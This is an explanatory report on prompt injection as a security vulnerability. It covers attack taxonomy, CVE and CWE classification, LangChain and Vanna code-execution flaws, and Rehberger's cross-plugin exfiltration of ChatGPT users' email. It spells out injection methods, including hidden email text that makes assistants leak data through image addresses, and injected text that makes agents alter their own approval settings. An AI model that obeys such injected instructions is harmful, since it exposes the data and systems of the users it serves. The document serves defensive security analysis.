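# When prompt injection counts as a security vulnerability

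## How text a model reads becomes an action, and when that is a vulnerability

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. The operator is the company or developer that built a product around the model and wrote its standing instructions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He coined the name in 2022, when most language models did little more than answer in a chat window.

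A model only produces text, so an injection by itself changes only that text. Whether it harms anyone depends on the software around the model. A browser may load a web address that the model wrote, a mail program may send a message, or a computer may run a command. Security teams still disagree about where in this process the vulnerability lies, and their answer affects whether the company fixes the product, warns the public, and pays the person who found the flaw.

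### One stream of text

Database software can keep commands separate from data. In a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes in the visitor's text as a value, which the database engine never interprets as a command.

A language model takes in everything as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Software joins the separate messages of a chat before the model processes them. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a popular library for running models, shows how three stored messages, each labeled with its speaker, become a single string with short markers where each speaker's turn begins. Everything else the product fetches goes into the same string. Microsoft explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) that when a user asks for a summary of a web page,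 the product attaches the text of the page to the user's request and sends both to the model.

The markers do have some effect. Model makers train their systems to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and to give no authority to web pages, uploaded files or the results of tools (functions a model can call, such as a web search). This training makes models more likely to obey the ranking but does not guarantee it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several models to recognise which marker surrounded a passage. They used the same neutral passages under every marker so that the classifiers could not rely on the wording. When they put text written in the style of a user inside the marker for tool results, the classifiers for three of the models still rated it 79 to 88 per cent likely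 to be the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task) send out private data, the success rate rose from about 2 per cent where this confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that we should not expect a cure like the parameterised query, because present defences try to impose a distinction between "instruction" and "data" on a technology that does not make one. Some researchers want to change the technology. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a model design that rotates the numerical representation of data, so that data and instructions are represented differently from the first step. Models built this way separated the two better in tests, but the design does not guarantee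 separation. OpenAI, which sells agents that browse the web, has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques, put the definitions in a compact form. They write everything the model receives as

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where s is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is the data: retrieved documents, web pages, tool results and the like. An attacker inserts some text x. If x goes into u, the injection is direct, and if it goes into d, the injection is indirect. It succeeds when the model's response breaks the rules in s or departs from what the user meant by u. Since a model can answer the same input differently on different occasions, success is a probability, and the attacker looks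 for the x that makes it as high as possible.

In an example of direct injection, a customer types a message that gets a shop's support chatbot to recommend a competitor, even though the operator has told it to discuss only the shop's own goods. For indirect injection, David C imagines a recruiter whose software uses a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. A candidate can hide a sentence in the CV, invisible to a human reader, that tells the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

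A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to produce content its maker forbids. For example, a user might put a request for a napalm recipe inside a story about a character who has no restrictions. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish jailbreaks, which are defined by the attacker's goal of getting content the model's training should make it refuse, from injections, which are defined by their method of overriding someone else's instructions. If the user is talking to a model with no system prompt, there are no instructions from anyone else to override, so the napalm story is only a jailbreak. An attack can be both, for instance when text on a web page gets an assistant to write something its maker prohibits.

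People use the term "prompt injection" more loosely outside the research papers. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses it only for cases in which a third party misleads the model, which excludes direct injection. Willison complains that many people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. He argues that developers who make this mistake tend to dismiss the whole subject, because a chatbot that gives out a forbidden recipe embarrasses the company that trained it but doesn't harm the developers' own customers.

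Until early 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks by someone else, which they called "indirect prompt injection". They classified the ways to deliver the injected text: put it on a page that a search will find, send it by email, trick users into pasting it themselves, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. They also tested the attack on real products. Bing Chat could then read the open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, and they found that text on the page steered the model even when the user could not see it.

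Besides data theft, the harms they listed included fraud, intrusion into other systems, messages that spread themselves like a computer worm, slanted or false summaries, and making the assistant unusable. Their reasoning rested on a comparison from older computer security. When a product feeds retrieved text to a model, processing the text comes close to executing it. How close depends on what the product lets the model's output do.

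### One email in four products

Security engineers often trace an attack from a source to a sink. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the source as a way to influence the system and the sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In a language model product, the sink is the component that acts on the model's output, such as a browser page, a tool call, a shell (the program that runs typed commands) or a database. The idea predates language models. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* uses "activation point" for the place where an attacker's input takes effect, which in SQL injection is the database server. So an attack has four links: the attacker's text, the model, the sink, and the effect on a victim.

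An invented email makes the links easier to see. A stranger writes to Ines, who has a dentist's appointment on Tuesday and the confirmation for it in her mailbox. The visible part of the email advertises garden chairs. Beneath it, in white letters on a white background, the stranger has written directions for any AI assistant that processes the message, asking it to add three lines to the end of its summary:

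- an image reference of the kind web pages use, with an address on the stranger's own server that ends in the day of Ines's next appointment
- a request, in the format a mail tool expects, to send the word "hello" to one of Ines's colleagues
- a command that creates an empty file

Ines has four assistants and asks each to summarise the day's mail. Suppose the injection works every time. The model then writes identical text in all four products: a sentence about garden chairs, followed by the image reference, the mail request and the command.

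One product only displays plain text, so Ines sees the sentence about chairs and then some gibberish. Nothing has left her mailbox or changed on her computer.

Another product renders links and images. To display the image, Ines's browser requests it from the stranger's server, at an address ending in "Tuesday". The stranger reads the day of the appointment in the server's log. This is exfiltration, the sending of private data to an attacker. It is also zero-click, since Ines only used the product in the ordinary way. If the stranger had used a link instead of an image, Ines would have had to click on it. The mail request and the command appear on the page as text, because this product has no way to carry them out.

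The assistant that can send mail shows the image reference as raw characters, but its mail tool recognises the request and sends a colleague a "hello" from Ines's real address. Spam filters that check for forged senders will not flag the message, because it did come from her account.

In the product that can run code, the command runs with whatever permissions Ines has given the assistant, and an empty file appears.

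Unlike this example, real products often have several sinks at once, and they usually pass tool requests through a dedicated format instead of extracting them from a summary, though the model still generates that format token by token. A real attacker would also aim to do harm. If "Tuesday" were a password-reset code, "hello" were a link to a fake login page, and the empty file were a malicious program, the model's task would be no harder, but Ines and her colleagues would be in serious trouble.

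The example also suggests where a fix can go. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that data could leak from a Microsoft product through image URLs, Microsoft blocked that route with ordinary code, so even a successful injection could no longer send data out that way. Willison, who has collected dozens of such cases, found that vendors usually did the same, blocking the route without changing the model.

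### What makes it a vulnerability

The nearest thing to an official definition of a vulnerability comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which keeps a public list of known vulnerabilities in products and gives each one a number. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Confidentiality means that private data stays private, integrity means that nobody alters data or systems without permission, and availability means that the system keeps working. The definition also covers conditions that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

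By this measure, the image that leaked "Tuesday" is a loss of confidentiality, though a trivial one. The mail and the file are losses of integrity, because a stranger caused changes that Ines never authorised. The gibberish in the plain-text product is none of these, and under the rules, behaviour without a security impact should not be treated as a vulnerability. Microsoft takes the same position on indirect injection in its own products. Any text in a prompt influences the output, and the company calls this a vulnerability only when the influence has a security impact, such as exfiltration or an unintended action. Some researchers disagree and regard the injection itself as the flaw.

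Two more CVE rules affect language models. First, the people who assign CVE numbers may not refuse one solely because the product is AI. Second, getting past a defence that was always imperfect does not normally count as a vulnerability by itself. Many products screen incoming text with a filter for suspicious instructions, and on a plain reading of the second rule, a message that gets through such a filter but achieves nothing is not a vulnerability. Much of this is a matter of judgement, and the company that made the product often judges first, since many suppliers can assign CVE numbers for their own software. Under the rules, an assigner who is still undecided after a fair effort should lean towards giving a number.

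Three other terms recur alongside CVE. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is the public list of types of software weakness, rather than of flaws in particular products. CVSS is a formula that scores a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. A bug bounty programme is a company's published offer to pay outsiders for vulnerability reports, under its own rules, which may differ from those of other organisations.

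All of them depend on the idea of a security boundary, which is a line between parties or privileges that a system's maker promises to enforce. Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* lists the boundaries in Windows. For example, one user may not read or alter another user's data without authorisation, and a website may not reach outside the browser's sandbox. Microsoft treats as boundaries only the components it has named as such. It does not promise to protect the kernel, the innermost part of the system, from an administrator, so an administrator who tampers with the kernel has crossed no boundary. Some engineers use "trust boundary" to mean much the same thing.

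Current models, in David C's words, "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data", so the boundary that matters in Ines's case is outside the model, between the owner of a mailbox and a stranger who can only send mail to it. The stranger crosses that boundary when their text makes the browser, the mail tool or the shell act with Ines's access. If Ines had typed the three lines herself, the same file would have appeared, but nobody would have crossed the boundary. Direct injection can still be a security matter, but only if it affects someone other than the person typing. For example, if the command ran on the operator's server instead of Ines's own machine, a curious user could reach the operator's files.

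The remaining category is the content issue, which is output that is harmful, false or forbidden but crosses no security boundary. Most jailbreaks are content issues. They can still have consequences, because people act on what they read. Greshake and colleagues warned that a model placed between users and their information could give them slanted summaries in a confident tone. In David C's recruiter example, the product outputs only a score, but a candidate who uses a hidden sentence may still get an interview that someone else deserved. Whether that is a wrong answer or a breach of integrity depends on what the recruiter's system was guaranteed to do, and few systems come with explicit guarantees of this kind.

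### The confused deputy

Computer security called programs like Ines's mail assistant "confused deputies" long before there were language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept statistics on its own use. The staff therefore gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, found that it was, and let it overwrite the records.

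The user had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did, and the user got the compiler to use that right for them. Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters", with some authority from each and no way to keep the two apart. This made it a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using authority they don't have themselves. An assistant that reads Ines's mail is in the same position. Its access to the mailbox, the mail tool and the shell comes from Ines, but some of the text that steers it comes from a stranger.

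Hardy's remedy was for the compiler to hold, for each file, a single token that both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it. The user would then have to supply such a token for the debugging file, and a user without one for the billing records could not direct the compiler there. David C doubts that anything similar will work inside a language model, and calls models "inherently confusable" deputies, so the remedy has to be outside the model. When a model processes information from some party, David C recommends that its privileges drop to those of that party, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger cannot send mail as Ines, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to either.

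The rule is sound, but following it sacrifices a lot of usefulness. Much of a mail assistant's appeal is that it can read a message from someone new and act on it. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed a month in which Rehberger published a new flaw in an AI tool every day. Willison suspected that the flaws vendors left unfixed were mostly those whose repair would have made the tool much less useful.

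### The lethal trifecta, and what it leaves out

Willison offers users a quicker check, which he calls the lethal trifecta. An agent is at risk of leaking data if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. Any web request counts as communication, including one that only loads an image.

Ines's plain-text product can access her mail and reads messages from strangers, but it passes because it can't send data out. The mail assistant has all three capabilities, and so does the product that renders images, which may surprise a developer who thinks of images as decoration. For the product that runs code, the answer depends on whether the code can reach the internet.

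The test is easy to apply because it considers only what a product can do, not how well its model resists injection. For the same reason, meeting it is a warning sign rather than proof of a vulnerability, since a product with all three capabilities may still effectively block data from leaving. The test also explains why adding tools one at a time is risky. A tool that reads private files and a tool that fetches web pages may each be harmless alone, but a user who connects both to one assistant gives it all three capabilities, even if neither supplier made a mistake.

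But the trifecta tests only for data theft, and plenty of harm involves no theft. If the product that runs code loses its connection to the internet, it passes the test, but the stranger's command still runs and could delete Ines's files as easily as create an empty one. *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026), which announces new rules at a bug bounty programme for AI products, sorts violations by agents into read (data gets out), write (someone alters data or settings) and execute (code runs without permission), and the trifecta covers only the first.

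Rehberger's reports from August 2025 include several attacks of the other kinds. Injected text could make Amp, a coding agent, edit its own settings file to turn on commands that its user had not enabled. It could also make Devin, another coding agent, open a connection through which outsiders could reach the machine. Either attack may later lead to stolen data, but the damage begins before then. Rehberger describes the pattern as a chain from prompt injection to a confused deputy to an automatic tool call. Many products try to break this chain at the last step by asking the user to approve each action. That works only if the agent cannot change the settings that control when it has to ask.

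## LangChain's calculator and how flaw catalogues classify injected instructions

Ines's code-running assistant is fictional, but by early 2023 developers could build something close to it in a few lines of code. LangChain, an open-source library for connecting language models to data and other software, supplied ready-made "chains" that sent a user's request to a model and used the reply to trigger a further step. One chain, LLMMathChain, was a calculator. Models of the time were unreliable at arithmetic, so the chain had the model translate a question into a short Python program, then ran the program to get the answer.

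### From a maths question to a running program

Several people found the flaw in this design independently. Among them was the AI Red Team at the chip company NVIDIA, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weak points. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* follows a question through the chain:

1. A user types a question in ordinary language, for example about the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers.
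2. The chain puts the question into a fixed template, which asks the model for Python code that solves it.
3. The model replies with code, which at this point is only text.
4. The chain passes the text to Python's `exec` function, which runs whatever it receives as a program.
5. The chain formats the result and shows it to the user.

The design relies on a template about maths producing only code about maths. Instead of a question, NVIDIA's team typed an instruction to repeat a piece of code exactly. The model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, repeated it, and the chain ran it. The team's code only listed the contents of a file, but nearly any other Python program would have run too.

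In a web application, all this happens on the operator's server. Anyone who could type into the question box could therefore run code there with the application's access. Security engineers call this remote code execution, or RCE. The injection was direct, but it crossed a security boundary because the server didn't belong to the attacker.

The first report reached LangChain through a public GitHub issue on 30 January 2023, and two more followed in February. LangChain did not fix the flaw promptly, so NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March. CVE-2023-29374 appeared on 5 April. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10. A flaw gets that score if anyone can exploit it over a network, without an account or a victim's help, and if it can seriously damage confidentiality, integrity and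 availability. The score fits an application that offers the calculator to the public, but the same code would be harder to reach behind a company login.

INCIBE files the flaw under CWE-74, a broad type that covers all injection. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023), adds the narrower CWE-94, code injection. Both types are older than language model products and apply to any software.

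### The repair and two relapses

LangChain replaced `exec` with a function from numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions, and by version 0.0.141 NVIDIA's exploit no longer worked. The fix did not change the model, so a user could still get it to write anything, but a component that only does arithmetic should be unable to run a command to read a file.

But numexpr did more than arithmetic. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that its evaluation function called Python's `eval`, which is similar to `exec`, without properly checking the input. This flaw, discovered in July 2023, exposed the calculator to attack again and also scored 9.8. That October, LangChain added a chain for symbolic maths, meaning algebra with letters as well as numbers. The chain used a function from another library, sympy, which also relied on `eval`. The resulting flaw, CVE-2024-46946, was published in September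 2024 and was the third to score 9.8, according to cve.yack.one's *Langchain Experimental*.

LangChain was repairing the right component each time it replaced the evaluator, but it still ended up with an evaluator that ran code. Anyone making this kind of repair has to know how the replacement, and every library it depends on, handles hostile input.

Meanwhile the company changed how it presented the risk. In July 2023 LangChain (2023) announced a separate package, `langchain_experimental`, and moved every component that had raised a CVE into it. Developers could still use those components, but they now had to install a separate package labelled experimental.

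### Why the calculator was an easy case

The developers who discussed the flaw on GitHub agreed that a maths question should not run commands on a server, but they argued about how to contain code that a model had written. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes proposals to use a restricted version of Python, a scaled-down container or WebAssembly, a format that can run code in isolation.

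Without its model, the calculator would be a web page with a box for questions and a server that passes the contents of the box straight to `exec`. Any reviewer would reject that. A model placed between the box and `exec` may change the text, but an attacker can ask for it to come through unchanged. In *CWE-1426*, MITRE, the American nonprofit that maintains the CWE list, says that many real vulnerabilities that people attribute to prompt injection look like ordinary injection, except that the input reaches the vulnerable component from a model instead of directly from the attacker. MITRE compares this to second-order SQL injection, in which an application stores hostile text and later builds a database command out of it.

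The design was unsafe even without an attacker. LangChain pointed out that a model can cause the same destruction by mistake.

NVIDIA nevertheless calls prompt injection the core issue, because the model followed the user's text as instructions and disregarded the template. This correctly explains how the attack works, but it is less useful as a guide to fixing the flaw, since no model is immune to injection. NVIDIA's advice mostly concerns what happens after the model replies. It tells developers to treat all model output as potentially malicious, check it before use, and make each call to an outside service with the lowest privilege of anyone who contributed to the prompt. The last recommendation is essentially the rule David C endorsed two years later.

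Agreement also came easily because a calculator doesn't need a whole programming language. Other LangChain agents, which analysed spreadsheets and tables, kept using `exec` after the calculator was fixed, with a warning in their documentation that code written by a model could be harmful. These agents work by running Python, so switching them to an arithmetic evaluator would have made them useless. Restricting them to pandas, Python's usual library for tables, would not have solved the problem either, because pandas can read and write files. The operator of such a product has to decide where the code may run and what it may access.

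### Vanna and the chart nobody suspected

Vanna is a Python library that lets people put questions to a database in ordinary language. A model turns each question into SQL, the command language of databases, and Vanna runs it. Researchers at JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software, suspected this could allow SQL injection. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) reports that they found a more serious problem in another part of the library.

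After the database answers, Vanna can chart the results. JFrog found that it does this by sending the model a second prompt, which asks for Python code that draws the chart with the Plotly graphics library, and then passing the reply to `exec`. A user's question could influence this second prompt as well as the first. An attacker could therefore word a question so that the model wrote code of the attacker's choosing instead of chart code, and Vanna would run it. The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in LLM to SQL library makes prompt injection fun* adds that the attacker could disguise the code as a valid database query.

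Charts were on by default, so a developer who connected Vanna's `ask` function to a public form would have exposed the flaw without choosing to run model-written Python. A read-only database account, which a careful developer might have thought sufficient, would have protected the tables from changes but would not have prevented attacks through the charts.

JFrog's *Vanna prompt injection RCE* (2024), the advisory of 31 May 2024, scores the flaw, CVE-2024-5565, at 8.1, despite The Stack's headline. GCVE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024), a page in a public vulnerability database, classifies it as CWE-94. Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to hardening the library, which leaves much of the work to the developers who use it. `exec` had no simple substitute here, though it had seemed to have one in the calculator, because charts vary far more than sums. A safer design would let the model choose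 a chart type and the columns to plot, and have ordinary code draw the chart, though users would lose some flexibility.

### How Liu and colleagues searched for more

The first systematic search for this pattern began while LangChain was still repairing its calculator. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, started with frameworks, the libraries from which developers assemble applications. They counted a framework function as vulnerable if it takes a user's input, involves a model, and ends by executing code that comes from the model's reply or from the input itself. In slightly simplified notation, a function that receives the input I is vulnerable if it leads to

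E(C), where C comes from M(I) or from I

Here M(I) is the model's response to the input, C is runnable code, and E is what executes it. The calculator meets the definition, with `exec` as E.

LLMSmith reads a framework's source code without running it and works out which functions call which others. It looks for a path from a function that an application developer would use to a dangerous one such as `exec`. One path in LangChain began at the agent for analysing tables. LLMSmith extracted 51 paths from 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, with a false positive rate of 13.7 per cent. Its developers then tested on their own machines which of the paths an attacker could exploit.

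The team found 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read or write arbitrary files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. Thirteen received CVE numbers, six of them with a severity score of 9.8. The team earned $1,350 in bug bounties.

Liu and colleagues then looked for applications in real use. They searched public code repositories for projects that called the vulnerable functions and noted the web addresses where those projects were running. They also used keywords from the projects' descriptions to find similar applications in app markets, whose source code they could not see. This gave them 51 applications to attack. A model can invent the output of a program that never ran, so they first had to test whether each application was executing code. If an attack seemed to be blocked, they tried to get around the application's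 protections. They successfully attacked 17 of the 51, achieving remote code execution in 16 and SQL injection in one.

Liu and colleagues chose these applications because they looked vulnerable, so the success rate of one in three does not apply to applications in general. The other 34 were not necessarily safe, since isolation, a blocked network connection or chance variation in the model's reply could each make an attack fail.

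These results date from the GPT-3.5 period, and the totals changed quickly even during the study. An early version of the study had 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023). By 2024 the pattern was familiar enough to serve as a textbook example. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, illustrates remote code execution with a maths web application that works just like LangChain's calculator.

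*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities, some in products where the attack passes through a model and others in the software around models. The dataset is meant to test how well language models can repair such flaws, so it does not measure what share of products are vulnerable. Any collection of CVEs also omits flaws that a company fixes and pays a bounty for without requesting a CVE number, as has happened with coding agents on GitHub.

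### Two new weakness types

When LangChain's calculator received its CVE number, CWE had no weakness type for text entering or leaving a language model. Analysts classified such flaws by the sink, the component that acts on the model's output. NVIDIA had found two other vulnerable LangChain chains. One let a user make the server fetch any web address, which is server-side request forgery (CWE-918), and the other let a user run database commands, which is SQL injection. All three attacks overrode a template, but the flaws belong to different types because different components acted on the output.

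MITRE added CWE-1426, for model output, in July 2024 and CWE-1427, for model input, that November. *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to tell user input from the developer's directives. In MITRE's example, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. An attacker types a request for a pirate's poem about parrots after one of the entry numbers, and gets the poem. Because the program already encodes the reply so that a browser can't run it as a script, the poem is only a content issue.

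MITRE's fix is to check that each input consists of "CWE-" followed by digits before putting it into the prompt. This works because the program needs only two numbers. MITRE also rates sanitising user input in general as highly effective, which looks optimistic when the input is a maths question or an email. Liu and colleagues note that many wordings can get a model to produce the same code, and a filter would have to catch them all.

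The entry lists "prompt injection" as an alternate term but doesn't cover everything called by that name. MITRE advises analysts to consider another type when the problem is that the product used third-party content it should never have trusted, as can happen in indirect injection. It gives the same advice for jailbreaks.

A flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, fits CWE-1427 well. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* records that a logged-in user could insert crafted content into an AI agent's instructions and make commands run under other users' names. GitLab traced the flaw to the code that assembles the agent's conversation, and announced the fix in October 2026.

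By early December 2026, 32 CVEs carried this type, according to *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The count is a poor guide to how common such flaws are. It includes a flaw in IBM i, an operating system for business computers, whose description involves no language model. The calculator and Vanna aren't counted because their records use the older types.

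CWE-1426 covers products that do not properly check whether a model's output complies with the intended security, content or privacy policy. That could describe almost any flaw in this report. MITRE discourages analysts from using it for real vulnerabilities, partly because people often misinterpret it. Instead, MITRE suggests CWE-94 if the product executes the output as code, and CWE-116 if the product should have encoded the output first. For most prompt injections, MITRE suggests CWE-77, command injection. CWE-1427 is now a more specific form of CWE-77.

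Some companies use CWE-1426 anyway. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three CVEs, one from Microsoft and two from Mattermost, a workplace chat product. One of the Mattermost flaws fits the category reasonably well. Mattermost's AI assistant did not restrict which web domains the model could contact, so an injection could send out data from a server that the victim had access to. The other flaw let users find out when colleagues had read a channel. This was a failure to enforce permissions and seems unrelated to validating model output.

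MITRE's example of CWE-1426 ends in cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs in a victim's browser with the privileges of a trusted site. In it, a web interface for ChatGPT checked what users typed but did not sanitize the model's replies, so a script in a reply could run in the page. XSS has its own type, CWE-79, which is far older than chatbots. The disputed CVE for DeepSeek's chat page concerns a similar path from model output to XSS.

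MITRE has continued to revise the list. In April 2026 it published *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection of 17 types, 13 of them general ones such as code injection and XSS. MITRE acknowledged there that it was still difficult to distinguish attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses. CWE 5.0 followed in October. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), this version can record that two types overlap and can place a weakness at a stage of AI development, such as training. The update changed the examples in CWE-1427 but kept the definition.

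### OWASP's separate entries

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a widely used list of web application risks, has a separate top ten to make developers aware of the main risks in applications built on language models. Prompt injection has its own entry, LLM01. Another entry covers applications that pass a model's output to a browser, a shell or a database without adequate checks. The 2023 list called this entry "Insecure Output Handling" and numbered it LLM02. The 2025 list renamed it "Improper Output Handling" and numbered it LLM05, so it helps to check which edition a report cites.

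*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), a survey that goes through the OWASP list, illustrates prompt injection with instructions hidden in a CV and recommends limiting a model to the functions it needs. The CV example shows why OWASP separates prompt injection from output handling. The hidden instructions can distort a candidate's score even if the recruiter's software handles the model's output perfectly, and software that runs whatever a model writes is unsafe even if nobody injects anything. The calculator belongs under both entries, but LangChain's repairs all dealt with output handling.

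| Entry | Example | What the repair changes |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427, input used for prompting | GitLab's agent instructions | The code that assembles the model's input |
| CWE-1426, unvalidated model output | Mattermost's unrestricted web requests | The check between the model and its tools |
| CWE-94, code injection | Vanna's charts | The code that executes the model's reply |
| CWE-79, XSS | The ChatGPT web interface | The code that displays the reply in a page |
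| OWASP, prompt injection | Hidden instructions in a CV | What the model reads and how much depends on its answer |
| OWASP, improper output handling | LangChain's calculator | The function that receives the model's code |

### Which team gets the repair

In a large company, different people are probably responsible for the pieces of code in the table's last column, and a report's label influences who receives it. The flaw in Vanna could be labelled CWE-94 or CWE-1427. Its CVE record gives only CWE-94, but MITRE also lists it as an example of CWE-1427, with the injected prompt leading to the injected code.

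Suppose a company with a product like Vanna receives JFrog's report. If the security team labels it CWE-1427, it will probably go to the people who write the prompts. They can reword the template, filter the questions or change to a model that resists injection better. Because a model's replies vary, MITRE advises testing each case several times, and testing again whenever the model changes. If the team labels it CWE-94, the report goes to whoever maintains the call to `exec`. They can remove the call or confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. Liu and colleagues warn that sandboxes can be bulky and that strict ones may break a framework's features, so this fix is harder than it may appear. Still, a good sandbox limits the damage when an attack succeeds, whereas better prompts only make success less likely.

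The choice of label matters less if the report lists both types. In November 2026 Amazon published a flaw in Kiro Web, its hosted service for coding with agents, and filed it under both CWE-1427 and CWE-78, which covers operating system command injection. Crafted content could run commands in a subscriber's environment when the agent repeated it back to the user. The attack depended on the agent using particular models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3-coder-next, so whoever chose the model had some influence over the risk. But a service that runs commands because its agent has quoted them needs a fix in its own code, whichever model it uses.

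## ChatGPT plugins that let a web page read a user's email

LangChain's calculator and Vanna each ran model-generated code within a single library, so one set of maintainers could fix the flaw. The plugins that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in spring 2023 involved software from several companies. A plugin let ChatGPT call another company's service, such as one that searched for flights or fetched web pages, and a user could enable several at once. When a web page took control of a conversation, three companies could each say that their own part had worked correctly.

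### From a web page to the mailbox

Johann Rehberger, who publishes his findings on the blog Embrace The Red, first saw one plugin trigger another when he had ChatGPT open a web page and text on the page made it search for flights through Expedia's plugin. The search was harmless, so he looked for a plugin with more access and found Zapier's. Zapier connects online services, and its plugin let ChatGPT read a user's email, files and Slack messages. Users granted this access through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another without learning the password.

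Rehberger's post *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes an attack he developed in May 2023 by combining Zapier's plugin with WebPilot, a plugin that fetches web pages. The attacker puts instructions on a web page, and a victim who has both plugins enabled asks ChatGPT to read it. WebPilot fetches the text, and ChatGPT follows the instructions. It gets the victim's latest email through the Zapier plugin, summarises it in 20 words, and encodes the summary for use in a web address. ChatGPT then adds the summary to the end of an address on the attacker's server and has WebPilot fetch that address, which sends the summary to the attacker.

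The victim saw a notice that the injection had succeeded, but only because Rehberger had asked for one in his text. He had also told ChatGPT to print nothing else from the page and not to ask for permission, since it sometimes stopped to check with the user. An attacker who didn't own the page could do the same by adding text to it, for example in a comment.

Neither plugin malfunctioned. The Zapier plugin received a request from ChatGPT, which had the user's permission to make such requests, and WebPilot fetched an address that ChatGPT supplied. Together they supplied all three parts of Willison's trifecta. Zapier provided the private data, and WebPilot brought in the untrusted text and sent the summary out.

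### Request forgery, from browsers to plugins

Rehberger compared the attack to cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an old web vulnerability. After someone logs in to a website, the browser stores a cookie that identifies them and attaches it to later requests to that site. In a CSRF attack, a page on another site makes the browser send such a request. If a visitor is logged in to their bank, a hostile page might submit the bank's transfer form in the background, and the bank would receive it with a valid cookie. Rehberger's own example is a page that makes the visitor's browser change the firewall settings on their home router. The browser is a confused deputy because it uses the visitor's authority on behalf of the attacker.

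A website like the bank's has a good defence, which is to put a secret, unpredictable value in its own form and reject any submission that lacks it. The hostile page cannot copy the value, because browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading another site's responses. For the same reason, the attacker can send a request but not see the response. A forged request to display someone's bank balance is useless to them, so developers mainly protect requests that change something.

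In the new attack, which Rehberger calls cross-plugin request forgery, ChatGPT takes the browser's place. A web page makes it send a request the user never intended, and the plugin accepts the request because the user granted access earlier. *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, a later post on his blog, stresses that requests that only read data are dangerous here too. ChatGPT receives the plugin's answer as text in the same conversation as the attacker's instructions, and it has several ways to pass that text on. A plugin that can only read email would need little protection against ordinary CSRF, but a forged request to it through ChatGPT could expose the whole mailbox. A secret value like the bank's would not help, because ChatGPT also sends the genuine requests and would include the value in the forged ones.

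Zapier quickly began to require confirmation that provably came from the user. Rehberger considered this proof essential because an attacker could tell ChatGPT to open an ordinary confirmation link in the chat. He also wanted OpenAI to change the platform so that one plugin could not call another by default, and to specify which threats ChatGPT would handle and which it left to plugin developers.

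### Chat with Code

OpenAI then published criteria for its plugin store, under which it would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation. Rehberger concluded in *Plugin Vulnerabilities* that OpenAI was not enforcing these criteria. He collected the descriptions of all 445 approved plugins and found that 51 used OAuth, which suggested that they could act for a user or reach private data. He tested only a few of the 51 and found several that an attacker could use to read personal information, steal secrets or run code on remote machines. We don't know how many of the rest were vulnerable.

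One was Chat with Code, which connected ChatGPT to a user's account on GitHub, where programmers keep their code in public or private repositories. Rehberger wrote a web page that made ChatGPT switch all of a user's private repositories to public. Anyone could then download the code, so the attack didn't need a second request to send it to the attacker.

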